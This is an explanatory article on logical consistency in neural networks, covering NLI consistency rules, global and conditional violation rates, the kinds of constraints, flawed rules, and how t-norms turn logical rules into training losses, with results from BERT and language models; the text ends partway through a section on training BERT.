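# Training neural networks to be logically consistent without extra labels

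## What does it mean for a network to be logically consistent, and why does checking it need no labels?

A neural network is logically consistent if its answers to related questions can all be true together. A network can answer most questions correctly and still be inconsistent. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with three sentences. Sentence P is "John is on a train to Berlin", H is "John is traveling to Berlin", and Z is "John is having lunch in Berlin". P entails H. H contradicts Z, because John cannot be eating in a city he has not reached, so P must also contradict Z. A model then available through a public online demo labelled P as entailing H and H as contradicting Z, but did not label P and Z a contradiction.

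Detecting the inconsistency in these answers doesn't require knowing the correct answer for any of the three pairs. Consistency training can therefore use a rule about how answers must fit together to supply some of the training signal that usually comes from labelled answers.

### Networks, labels and rules

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. When a task has a fixed set of possible answers, the last layer usually turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the most probable answer is the prediction. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how bad the current outputs are. Ordinarily, the loss compares the outputs with labels, the answers that human annotators have recorded, and it is low when the network gives those answers high probability.

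The Berlin example belongs to natural language inference (NLI), a standard test of language understanding. The input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the output is one of three labels. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) defines the label as entailment if the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely incorrect, and neutral otherwise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, give the premise "A little girl in a lush green field" and the hypothesis "A little girl rides her ox in a desert". The label is contradiction, because a desert is not a lush green field. If the hypothesis put the girl on an ox in the field instead, the label would be neutral, because the premise neither implies nor rules out an ox.

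An invariant, or consistency constraint, is a rule that a model's outputs on related inputs must jointly obey, whatever the correct answers are. Let E(P,H) mean that the model labels the pair (P,H) as entailment, and let C and N do the same for contradiction and neutral. The Berlin rule is then

E(P,H) ∧ C(H,Z) → C(P,Z)

where ∧ stands for "and" and the arrow for "if … then". The part before the arrow is the antecedent and the part after it is the consequent. A model can break such a rule in only one way, by outputs that make the antecedent true and the consequent false. If the antecedent does not hold, the rule is trivially satisfied. Three pairs with three possible labels each allow 27 combinations, and the Berlin rule excludes just two of them: entailment, contradiction, entailment; and entailment, contradiction, neutral.

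Every symbol in the rule stands for an output of the model, not a correct answer, so a program can check the rule on sentences that nobody has annotated. If the rule is valid and the model's outputs violate it, at least one of the three answers must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

### Two violation rates

Li and colleagues measure inconsistency in two ways. For a single rule, the global violation rate ρ and the conditional violation rate τ are

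ρ = (groups where the antecedent holds and the consequent fails) / (all groups)

τ = (groups where the antecedent holds and the consequent fails) / (groups where the antecedent holds)

When there are several rules, a group counts once in the numerator if the model breaks one or more of them. The denominator of τ is the number of groups in which at least one antecedent holds.

The global rate ρ can fall while the conditional rate τ rises. Suppose that, across 1,000 triples of sentences, the model's outputs satisfy the antecedent of the Berlin rule in 40 and break the rule in 20 of those. Then ρ is 2% and τ is 50%. Suppose further training makes the model answer "neutral" more often, so that the antecedent holds in only 10 triples, 8 of which break the rule. The global rate drops to 0.8%, which looks like an improvement, but the conditional rate rises to 80%.

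Real models show the same gap. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on two large NLI datasets and tested it on 100,000 triples of image captions. It broke the Berlin rule in 1.8% of all triples, but in 49.6% of those where the antecedent held, which implies that the antecedent held in only about 3,600 triples. In one comparison, the two rates moved in opposite directions for the rule that a contradiction must remain one when the two sentences are swapped. With 5% of the labelled data, a second round of ordinary training lowered the global rate from 25.3% to 22.1% but raised the conditional rate from 62.4% to 67.1%. Reporting only the global rate can therefore hide that a model usually breaks a rule in the few cases where the antecedent holds. The conditional rate, in turn, doesn't show how often the antecedent holds in a given dataset.

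### A label is also a rule

An ordinary labelled example fits the same form. Suppose an annotator has given the input x the label Y\*. The demand on the model is

true → Y\*(x)

where "true" is a statement that always holds. Because the antecedent holds for every example, the denominators of ρ and τ are the same number. The consequent fails exactly when the prediction differs from the label. Both rates then equal the share of wrong answers: 20 mistakes on 200 labelled pairs give ρ = τ = 10%, and an accuracy of 90%.

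Ordinary error is thus one kind of violation. A label provides outside information about a single input, whereas the Berlin rule provides none but applies to any three sentences. Writing both in one notation also lets a single training loss include labels and rules.

Researchers combined rules with statistical models well before this. Posterior regularization (Ganchev and colleagues, 2010) constrains the distribution that a model infers over unobserved answers, and constrained conditional models (Chang, Ratinov and Roth, 2012) add declared constraints to a learned model. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2016) brought the approach to deep networks through rule distillation. At each step, this method shifts the network's predictions towards ones that obey the rules, then trains the network to match both the shifted predictions and the true labels. One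 of the paper's rules was that a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the same sentiment as B.

### What "without extra labels" saves, and what it still costs

Checking consistency avoids the work of annotating answers. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), one of the two datasets behind the BERT results, has about 570,000 sentence pairs. For each photo caption, crowd workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Up to four more workers checked the label on about a tenth of the pairs. Li (2022), whose dissertation *Neural Learning with Logic for Data Efficiency* extends the 2019 work, writes that annotation is slowest and most expensive in fields such as medicine, where it takes experts, and that labelled knowledge goes out of date. The 100,000 caption triples took almost no work by comparison,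 because someone only had to draw captions from an existing collection and run the model on three pairs per triple.

The word "extra" matters, because the BERT models had already learned the task from labelled pairs. Human knowledge also enters in another place, the choice of the rule, and a plausible rule can be wrong. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, worked out what follows from three readings of the NLI labels:

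- On the material reading, "P entails H" means only that it is not the case that P is true and H false.
- On the strict reading, H must be true in every possible situation in which P is true.
- The existential reading adds that P itself must be possible, which suits a dataset whose premises are captions of real photographs.

The Berlin rule is valid on all three readings. The symmetry of contradiction is valid on the material and strict readings but not on the existential one. If the hypothesis describes something impossible, the premise contradicts it. Swapping the two makes the impossible sentence the premise, and on the existential reading a pair with an impossible premise counts as neutral.

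Other rules fail more clearly. Blanck and colleagues point to one that Jang and colleagues published in 2022: if P entails H and P contradicts Z, then H contradicts Z. This looks much like the Berlin rule but has an easy counterexample. "John is asleep on a train" entails "John is on a train" and contradicts "John is awake", yet John can be awake on a train. Training on this rule would push a network towards mistakes, while the falling violation rate would look like improvement.

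The method also needs groups of inputs that really have the relation the rule assumes, such as paraphrase or negation. Even the Berlin rule, which works with any three sentences, requires each sentence to keep its meaning from one pair to the next. A change in meaning can go unnoticed. Blanck and colleagues inspected 50 cases in which a model labelled a pair as a contradiction and the swapped pair as neutral. In 25 of them, the swapped premise used "The man" and the hypothesis used "A man", so a reader could reasonably think they were two different men. Some of the apparent inconsistency in such a test is therefore probably due to flawed groups of inputs.

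Groups that are easy to assemble can also be wasteful. Although Li and colleagues drew their captions at random from within a topic, the antecedent of the Berlin rule held in fewer than 4% of the triples, and the rest had no bearing on that rule.

### Consistent is not the same as accurate

A model that was right about everything would obey every valid rule. Short of that, the two properties come apart in both directions.

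This line of work began with the finding that an accurate model can be inconsistent. In 2019, a BERT model that scored about 90% on the SNLI test set broke the Berlin rule in about 46% of the unlabelled triples where the rule's antecedent held. The test was harsh because nobody had written the captions to entail or contradict one another, so many of the predictions that satisfied the antecedent may themselves have been wrong. Blanck and colleagues later built triples from pairs with known or intended labels and kept those where their model, a descendant of BERT, had labelled both input pairs correctly. On 3,001 such triples, the model gave the label that the Berlin rule requires 98.3% of the time. The two studies used different models and sentences, so the improvement cannot be credited to better models alone. It does suggest that a conditional violation rate depends on the collection of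 groups tested as well as on the model.

Large language models are also inconsistent. Srikanth and Rudinger split the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI test items into single facts. A premise that entails the whole hypothesis must also entail each fact in it, and similar rules cover the other two labels. The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than GPT-4o (89.8% against 88.5%) but less consistent; its labels for the whole and the parts agreed on only 84.0% of items, against 87.9%. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports inconsistency in much simpler tasks, with models placing the same event on different dates.

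A network can be consistent without being accurate. If it answers "neutral" to every pair, the antecedent of the Berlin rule never holds, so the global violation rate is zero and the conditional rate is undefined because its denominator is zero. On a test set with equal numbers of the three labels, this network is right a third of the time. Li and colleagues warn that training on their consistency rules without any labels can push every prediction towards "neutral".

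Language models also produce a less extreme version, in which the answers have content but are consistently wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives in its default response and repeats, in the same or different words, in all 15 further responses drawn at random. A model can therefore satisfy the invariant that the same question should get the same answer and still be wrong. Methods that raise consistency do not necessarily correct such errors. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* offers ways to repair contradictions, but reports finding no effective method that secures both self-consistency and agreement with reality.

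## Which kinds of consistency can be written as constraints?

A consistency constraint joins two relations. One holds between the inputs, and the other must then hold between the model's outputs. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give the general form:

R(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f(x) is the model's output for the input x. If R is "x₂ is the negation of x₁" and the outputs are probabilities, then S is "the two probabilities add up to 1". The constraint is valid only if every set of answers that could be true satisfies S.

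Writing a kind of consistency as a constraint therefore requires stating both relations and finding or producing inputs for which R holds. The table lists the main kinds. T(p) means the model accepts the statement p as true, and F(p) is the probability it gives to p. The symbol ¬ means "not", ↔ means "if and only if", and ⊕ means "exactly one of the two".

| Kind | Formula | Example | Inputs needed |
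|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | f(x) = f(x′) | "Is Paris in France?" and "Does Paris lie in France?" get the same answer | An input and a rewording |
| Symmetry | C(P,H) ↔ C(H,P) | "Ann is asleep" contradicts "Ann is awake" in either order | Two sentences, in both orders |
| Negation | T(p) ⊕ T(¬p) | Either "Iron is a metal" or "Iron is not a metal" | A statement and its negation |
| Double negation | T(p) ↔ T(¬¬p) | "Iron is a metal" and "It is not true that iron is not a metal" | A statement and its double negation |
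| Contraposition | T(p → q) ↔ T(¬q → ¬p) | "If Mary came, Sue came" and "If Sue did not come, Mary did not come" | A conditional and its reversed, negated form |
| Implication | T(p) → T(q) | If the model accepts "This is iron", it accepts "This is metal" | Two statements, the first implying the second |
| Monotonicity | F(p) ≤ F(q) | Rain this morning is no more probable than rain today | Two statements, the first implying the second |
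| Transitivity | E(P,H) ∧ E(H,Z) → E(P,Z) | "She plays with a red ball", "She plays with a ball", "She plays" | Three sentences, which make three pairs |
| Shape of one output | Exactly one of A, B, C, … | A picture of a handwritten digit shows one digit | A single input |
| Probabilities | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | Several linked questions |
| End states | end(d) = end(d′) | Two wordings of "book seat 4A" lead to the same booking | Two runs of one task from the same starting point |

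### Rules that demand the same output

Paraphrase is the simplest case because S is just equality. The remaining work is to produce the rewordings. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) groups them by whether they change the structure, the length or the surrounding context.

They can also come from logic. *LogicAsker* (2024) lists equivalences that hold whatever the statements are about. For example, "It is cold and it is winter" means the same as "It is winter and it is cold". *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) adds double negation and De Morgan's laws, one of which is ¬(A ∧ B) ↔ ¬A ∨ ¬B, where ∨ stands for "or". By this law, "Ann and Bob did not both come" means that Ann did not come or Bob did not. Its method uses such laws to rewrite the rules in a reasoning problem and leaves the facts as they are, so the right answer cannot change.

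An agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, can take different steps in two runs and succeed in both. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore compares the runs' end states instead of their words. Its rule uses a function φ that changes the task description and a function ψ that gives the expected relation between the end states. If φ only rewords the task, the end states must be equivalent.

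### Rules that demand a different output

Negating a true-or-false question should reverse the answer. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

A rule about negation can turn an existing label into a new one. *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* (2020) adds or removes a "not" in a training question and replaces the recorded answer with its opposite. The rule is more exact for probabilities, since a model that gives an event a probability of 0.3 must give 0.7 to the event not happening.

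A set of constraints needs rules for both paraphrase and negation. A network that ignored the word "not" could pass every paraphrase test, and training on paraphrases alone would not penalize this error.

### Rules that only exclude some outputs

A model that accepts "This is iron" must also accept "This is metal", but if it rejects the first, it may accept or reject the second. Accepting "This is metal" does not require it to accept "This is iron". *LFC-DA* (2025), a method for generating training examples from logical formulas, accordingly treats swapping the two parts of an implication as invalid reasoning. When a model outputs probabilities, the same rule is called monotonicity, and it requires that a statement be no more probable than anything it implies.

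Transitivity chains two such steps. In language inference, Li and colleagues use four versions:

- E(P,H) ∧ E(H,Z) → E(P,Z)
- E(P,H) ∧ C(H,Z) → C(P,Z), the Berlin rule
- N(P,H) ∧ E(H,Z) → ¬C(P,Z)
- N(P,H) ∧ C(H,Z) → ¬E(P,Z)

The third rule holds because any sentence that contradicts Z also contradicts every sentence that entails Z. If P contradicted Z, it would contradict H as well, and the label for P and H could not be neutral. Similarly, the fourth holds because if P entailed Z, and Z contradicts H, P would contradict H. Together the four rules exclude six of the 27 possible label combinations. BERT broke the last two in about 9% of the triples where the antecedent held, compared with 16.0% for the first and about half for the Berlin rule. Part of the gap arises because the last two rules allow two of the three labels, while the others allow only one.

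Checking transitivity takes a lot of computation. Cheng and colleagues point out that the number of triples grows with the cube of the number of statements, so 1,000 statements give about a billion ordered triples. They also warn that improving one kind of consistency does not necessarily improve another.

Probabilities allow limits on both sides. If a forecaster gives 0.7 to one event and 0.6 to another, the probability that both happen must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. It cannot exceed the smaller number, and the two events must overlap by at least 0.7 + 0.6 − 1. Other rules are exact equations. One requires the probability of P to equal its average over the cases where Q does and does not happen:

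F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q))

If F(Q) = 0.25, F(P | Q) = 0.8 and F(P | not Q) = 0.4, then F(P) must be 0.5. The Dutch-book theorem justifies such rules, because a bettor can win for certain against probabilities that break them. Paleka and colleagues use ten rules and allow some tolerance, since a language model rarely gives exactly the same number twice. A forecaster that gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation is on the borderline of failing.

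### Rules about a single output

Some constraints need only one input because they concern the parts of one structured answer. An example is the rule that exactly one class must be chosen. An ordinary classifier always satisfies this rule because it picks the most probable class. The rule matters when a network gives each class a separate yes-or-no score, since it could then output yes for two classes or for none.

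Constraints can also require a network's outputs to form a valid ranking or route. A network that ranks three items might produce nine yes-or-no outputs, one for each item in each position. Of the 512 possible combinations, only six are valid rankings, where each item has one position and each position has one item. For a route on a map, the chosen road segments must form an unbroken path from start to finish. These constraints don't determine which ranking or route is best.

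### True by definition or true of a domain

Rules also differ in what makes them true. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) uses a strict definition, under which an inference is logically valid only if it holds because of words such as "and", "not", "if" and "must", whatever the rest of the sentence means. "A is to the left of B, so something is to the left of B" is valid under this definition, but "A is to the left of B, so B is to the right of A" is not, because it depends on what "left" and "right" mean.

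For building constraints, it is more useful to divide rules loosely into those that are true by definition and those that depend on facts or conventions about their subject. De Morgan's laws, the left-right rule and the four transitivity rules for language inference are true by the definitions of logical words, ordinary words or the labels, so no discovery about the world could overturn them. "If it is iron, it is metal" and "a city lies in only one country" depend on facts or conventions. Some domain rules are set by law and go out of date as soon as the law changes. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of testing methods, describes a system for testing self-driving cars that extracts its rules from traffic law, and tests of tax software that compare how the tax due changes across income brackets.

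Domain rules add knowledge that definitions do not. For example, requiring a model that accepts "A golden retriever is a dog" to also accept "A golden retriever is a mammal" in effect teaches it that dogs are mammals.

### Careless rules

Since contradiction is symmetric, it is tempting to suppose that neutrality is too. Three sentences that Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, use to illustrate transitivity supply the counterexample. "The girl plays with a ball" entails "The girl plays". In the other order the label is neutral, because a girl who plays may or may not have a ball. Minervini and Riedel use a weaker rule that is correct:

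N(P,H) → ¬C(H,P)

Training a network on a constraint that made neutrality symmetric would push it away from predicting correct entailments. Li and colleagues had BERT label 100,000 pairs of captions in both orders. For 16,091 pairs, it predicted contradiction in one order only, which breaks the valid rule that contradiction is symmetric. For another 29,317, it predicted entailment in one order and neutral in the other, which no valid rule forbids. The neutrality constraint would count these as violations too, almost twice as many as the real ones.

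Conditionals in ordinary English cause a subtler problem. In textbook logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false or q is true, so contraposition is always valid. *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (2021) uses contraposition to derive further conditionals from those stated in a passage. But Holliday and colleagues note that almost all philosophers, linguists and logicians think the textbook reading poorly captures what "if" means. In their example, contraposition turns "If it's raining, then it's not raining hard", which a speaker can sensibly believe, into "If it's raining hard, then it's not raining", which is absurd.

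The same goes for adding a condition to the "if" part. A match will light if someone strikes it, but it doesn't follow that it will light if someone soaks it in water and then strikes it. Holliday and colleagues list this inference as controversial. Cheng and colleagues use the same match example to illustrate a strict logical rule that models should obey, so even specialists can propose a constraint that would teach a model something false.

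A model should give the same answer to a question and its paraphrase, but generated paraphrases may not preserve the original meaning. *SDA* (2022), a method for training sentence representations, generates rewordings by adding phrases such as "must", "should" or "have to" to the main verb, and treats the result as equivalent to the original. *SDA* acknowledges that this "slightly adjusts the meaning", but for many questions the change is not slight. For example, "The driver should stop at the light" can be true even if the driver goes straight through, whereas "The driver stops at the light" cannot. A constraint requiring the same answer for both would penalize a model for correctly distinguishing them.

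A generated negation can also be faulty if it changes one of the detailed conditions for resolving a forecasting question, because both questions could then resolve to yes. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write the linked questions, then used a second call to discard groups that lacked the intended relation. They also ranked 2,000 possible combinations of questions by relevance and kept the top 200 for each check, to avoid conditionals that link unrelated topics, such as the value of SpaceX and the rice harvest in Sri Lanka. These filters reduce the number of faulty groups, but they also depend on a model's judgement.

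### Testing constraints on pre-trained models

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of constraint on language models trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Each statement leaves a single token to fill in, as in "A golden retriever is a ___". The constraints are formulas built from propositions of the form M(x,y), which means that y is a valid completion of the text x.

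| Constraint | Formula | Example | Chance level | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | M(x₁,y₁) ∧ M(x₂,y₂) → M(x₁,y₂) | A golden retriever is a dog; every dog is a mammal; so a golden retriever is a mammal | 7/8 | 35.2–81.0% |
| Forward implication | M(x,y₁) → M(x,y₂) | If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | 3/4 | 45.2–82.8% |
| Negation | M(x,y) ⊕ M(¬x,y) | A golden retriever is, or is not, a dog | 1/2 | 15.9–23.1% |
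| Entity exclusivity | M(x,y₁) ⊕ M(x,y₂) | A golden retriever is a mammal or a reptile | 1/2 | 48.7–68.2% |
| Spatial exclusivity | Exactly one of two locations | Paris is in Germany or in France | 1/2 | 9.1–31.5% |

The first of the three scoring steps converts a token's probability into the probability that the token is valid. These differ because a true completion can have a low probability when many other words would also fit. For example, the small model SmolLM2-135M gives "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an". The method therefore multiplies the token's odds by an estimate of the number of plausible alternatives, which is about 53 in this case.

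The second step treats the propositions as independent and adds up the probabilities of every combination of truth values that satisfies the formula. For an implication whose first part has probability p and second part has probability q, the total is 1 − p(1 − q), since an implication fails only when the first part is true and the second is false. The last step compares this total with the chance level, which is its value when every proposition has a probability of one half. A model passes an example if its total is above the chance level, and its score is the share of examples it passes.

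Richardson and colleagues ran the tests on twelve models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They built the examples from two databases of facts and used a language model to filter out faulty ones, which left 307 to 975 examples per constraint, depending on the model family.

The models failed most often on negation and spatial exclusivity. By the formula for "exactly one", a model beats chance only if it gives one proposition a probability above one half and the other a probability below it. On roughly four out of five negation examples, the models either accepted the same word both with and without "not" or accepted it in neither case. Newer models of this type therefore still have the albatross problem of 2023. The negation result was similar under two other ways of converting the probabilities, where no model passed more than 21% of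 the examples. The results for spatial exclusivity varied much more. Gemma-3-12B, the largest of the four Gemma models, passed 23.8% of these examples under the main method but 44.4% and 59.4% under the alternatives, so much of that failure may come from the conversion.

Larger models unexpectedly scored lower. In the Gemma 3 family, scores fell from 81.0% for the smallest model to 40.4% for the largest on transitivity, and from 79.7% to 45.2% on forward implication. Llama 3 and Qwen3 showed the same trend, with one small exception in Qwen3. An example explains most of the decline. *Ctenocephalides felis* is a flea, and so an insect. The smallest Gemma model gave "flea" a probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, so the implication from flea to insect has a probability of about 0.98, well above the chance level of 0.75. Gemma-3-12B gave "flea" 0.83 and "insect" only 0.03, which lowers the implication's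 probability to about 0.19.

Yet the larger model is the one that identifies the animal correctly. It fails because the two words compete for the same blank and it gives the more specific one a higher probability. The small model passes largely because it gives the antecedent, the more specific statement, a low probability. Across the Gemma family, the average probability of the specific statement rose with model size from 0.53 to 0.70, while that of the broader statement fell from 0.70 to 0.45. In Llama 3, the probability of the specific statement stayed roughly level while that of the broader one fell.

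Richardson and colleagues caution against concluding that larger models are worse reasoners overall. They suggest that larger models may spread probability differently over related statements, which can lower consistency on one constraint while other abilities improve. Their caution is partly supported by a further test in the paper, which a model passes only if it gives enough probability to all the statements being true together, so rejecting the antecedent no longer helps. On this test, the decline with size disappears for Gemma 3 and Qwen3, but not for Llama 3. Every test also concerns a single missing token, so a model that rates "insect" as an unlikely completion might still answer yes when asked whether a flea is an insect.

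## How is a logical rule turned into a training loss?

A network's predicted labels either satisfy a rule or break it, but training requires a loss that changes gradually with the network's weights. Each training step uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Suppose the loss were 1 whenever a model broke the Berlin rule and 0 otherwise. The model labels P and Z "neutral" with probability 0.6 and gives "contradiction" only 0.3, which breaks the rule. A tiny change in the weights might raise 0.3 to 0.301, but the prediction would still be "neutral" and the loss would still be 1. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't show how to change the weights.

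The usual solution is to replace each yes-or-no prediction with its probability, so that E(P,H) becomes a number e(P,H), and to replace each logical connective with an arithmetic function. The rule then has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which training can gradually increase.

### Replacing logic with arithmetic

A t-norm is a function that stands in for "and". It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a third. The order and grouping of the inputs must make no difference, raising an input must never lower the result, and combining any number with 1 must leave that number unchanged. Infinitely many functions qualify, but three are in common use. Li and colleagues list them with matching versions of the other connectives:

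| Logic | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| A and B | ab | min(a, b) | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| A or B | a + b − ab | max(a, b) | min(1, a + b) |
| A implies B | min(1, b/a) | 1 if b ≥ a, otherwise b | min(1, 1 − a + b) |

When every input is 0 or 1, all three columns agree with ordinary logic. They differ only in between.

The last row follows from defining the truth value of "A implies B" as the largest number z, up to 1, for which "z and a" is no greater than b. When "and" is the product, the condition is za ≤ b, so z is b/a, capped at 1. The implication is therefore completely true whenever B is at least as probable as A.

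Implication can also be defined by reading "A implies B" as "not A, or B". For the product, this gives 1 − a + ab. Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, point out that this version gives "A implies A", which can never be false, a truth value of 1 − a + a², or only 0.75 when a is 0.5. A loss built this way penalizes a model for being uncertain about A, even though the rule places no constraint on A. The version in the table gives "A implies A" a value of 1 for every a.

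### From labels to cross-entropy, and from rules to new losses

Li and colleagues use the product column and then take the negative logarithm. The logarithm turns a product into a sum, and the loss is zero when the rule is completely true.

Applied to a labelled example, this procedure gives the loss that classifiers already use. The rule for a label was true → Y\*(x). "True" has the value 1, so the implication has the value min(1, y\*/1) = y\*, which is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. A dataset is a long "and" of such rules, so its truth value is the product of these probabilities, and the negative logarithm is

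L_ann = Σ −log y\*

The negative natural logarithm of a labelled dataset's truth value is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. If a model gives the correct labels of three examples probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the truth value of the dataset is their product, 0.09, and the loss is about 2.41.

The symmetry of contradiction is an implication in each direction. The product version is

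min(1, c(H,P)/c(P,H)) × min(1, c(P,H)/c(H,P))

One of the two factors is always 1, and the other is the smaller probability divided by the larger. The negative logarithm of that ratio is

L_sym = |log c(P,H) − log c(H,P)|

For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. This loss is stricter than the rule it came from. If a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in the other, it predicts the same label both times and satisfies the rule, but the loss is still 0.41. As a result, almost every pair is useful for training. When Li and colleagues trained a model with all the labels, they found a positive loss on 98.7% of the swapped training pairs in the first pass over the data.

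The Berlin rule has two statements in its antecedent, whose probabilities multiply. Its truth value is min(1, c(P,Z) / (e(P,H) × c(H,Z))), so the loss is

max(0, log e(P,H) + log c(H,Z) − log c(P,Z))

The other three transitivity rules have the same form. Where the consequent is a negation, as in ¬C(P,Z), the last term becomes log(1 − c(P,Z)). The transitivity loss L_tran is the sum of all four over every triple. The complete training loss is

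L = L_ann + λ_sym L_sym + λ_tran L_tran

where each λ is a weight that the researcher chooses. Only the first term needs labels.

### The Berlin rule under three t-norms

Suppose e(P,H) = 0.9, c(H,Z) = 0.8 and c(P,Z) = 0.3. The model assigns fairly high probabilities to both parts of the antecedent and a low one to the consequent. The last three rows of the table give the rate at which the loss changes with each probability. Training lowers probabilities with a positive rate and raises those with a negative rate.

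| | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the antecedent | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8 | 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 |
| Truth of the rule | 0.3/0.72 ≈ 0.42 | 0.3 | 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Loss (negative natural logarithm) | ln(0.72/0.3) ≈ 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| Rate for e(P,H) | 1.11 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Rate for c(H,Z) | 1.25 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Rate for c(P,Z) | −3.33 | −3.33 | −1.67 |

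The product loss changes all three probabilities, with the largest change to the doubtful consequent. The Łukasiewicz loss changes all three equally. The Gödel loss raises only the consequent's probability.

For the sentences about John and the train, the first two answers are correct and only the third is wrong. The product and Łukasiewicz losses still lower the probabilities of the two correct answers, because the rule doesn't identify which answer is wrong. Labelled examples have to keep those probabilities high. Without them, a network can also reduce the loss by giving the antecedent a low probability on every input.

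All three gradients are zero, as they should be, once the consequent is at least as probable as the antecedent. The Łukasiewicz gradient can also be zero when there is still something to learn. If e(P,H) = 0.5, c(H,Z) = 0.45 and c(P,Z) = 0.1, the two parts of the antecedent add up to less than 1, so the antecedent counts as completely false and the loss is zero. The product loss is 0.81. The problem is worse for long conjunctions, because the Łukasiewicz "and" of 100 labelled examples is zero unless the model gives the correct labels an average probability above 0.99, which is far higher than an untrained network gives them.

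In Gödel logic, most inputs get no gradient because a minimum depends only on its smallest member. Its implication is also discontinuous. In the example, the truth of the rule would rise with c(P,Z) to just under 0.8 and then jump to 1. In product logic, many small numbers can multiply to nearly zero, but the logarithm largely removes this problem by turning the product into a sum.

### Which t-norm trains best?

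Li and colleagues left this comparison to later research. Medina Grespan and colleagues made it two years later, using two criteria. The first was how well each t-norm preserves tautologies, statements that are true in every case. They averaged the truth value of each tautology over all possible inputs, and the Łukasiewicz t-norm scored best, with a perfect 1 on most of the tautologies tested.

The second criterion was learning, and here Łukasiewicz did badly. One network learned to read handwritten digits from 1,000 labelled images. Two others had to give the last digit of the sum and of the product of two images, and they learned only from 5,000 unlabelled pairs and rules such as "if the digits are 3 and 9, the sum ends in 2". The average accuracy of these two networks was:

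| Translation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Product, with implication as b/a | 88.0% |
| Gödel, with implication as "not A, or B" | 87.3% |
| Product, with implication as "not A, or B" | 76.9% |
| Łukasiewicz | 75.9% |

Changing only the implication made an 11-point difference here, though the gap between the two product versions shrank to under two points with 25,000 labelled digits. The table overstates how well the two losing t-norms work without modification. Gödel was unstable until the researchers started its training with the product loss, and for Łukasiewicz they had to replace the strict "and" with a plain sum.

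A simpler method did slightly better than any of these losses. The researchers first trained the digit network, then computed sums and products from its predictions and used them as pseudo-labels, which are training targets produced by a model instead of a human annotator. With 5,000 labelled digits, this raised accuracy from the product t-norm's 90.8% to 92.2%. The method works only because two digits determine their sum. The Berlin rule could supply a label for P and Z in the same way, but a rule that only excludes a label could not.

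The most recent comparison had a similar result. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained networks on pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum. The networks then classified single digits with 91.7% accuracy under the product, 87.5% under Łukasiewicz and 82.9% under Gödel. Computing the product through logarithms gave 90.5%, which was no improvement in this task. Takemura and Inoue attribute the product's success to short rules and plentiful supervision, which keep the network away from the near-zero values where the product's gradient fades.

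Longer rules could change the ranking. If ten conditions each have a truth value of 0.9, their conjunction has a truth value of 0.35 under the product, 0.9 under Gödel and 0 under Łukasiewicz. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025) recommends the minimum (Gödel) because it keeps a conjunction from shrinking towards zero, and suggests that smooth t-norms with values above the product might also help. The evidence for the product comes mostly from digit tasks and short rules, and NLI rules are also short.

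The choice affects decisions even without training. *T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification* (2026) applied the same 14 fixed legal rules to 1,035 cases and found that the product and Łukasiewicz versions led to significantly different decisions.

No t-norm fully captures what a formula means. For example, "A and A" means the same as "A", but if A has a truth value of 0.9, the product t-norm gives "A and A" 0.81 and the Łukasiewicz t-norm gives it 0.8. Two ways of writing the same rule can therefore produce different losses. Semantic loss avoids this problem by using the probability that the rule is true.

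### Training BERT on symmetry and transitivity

In 2019, Li and colleagues tested the product losses on BERT. They first trained the model in the ordinary way on SNLI and MultiNLI, a second large NLI dataset, and then for three more passes with the consistency losses added. Since extra training might help by itself, they also gave the comparison model a second round, with labels only.

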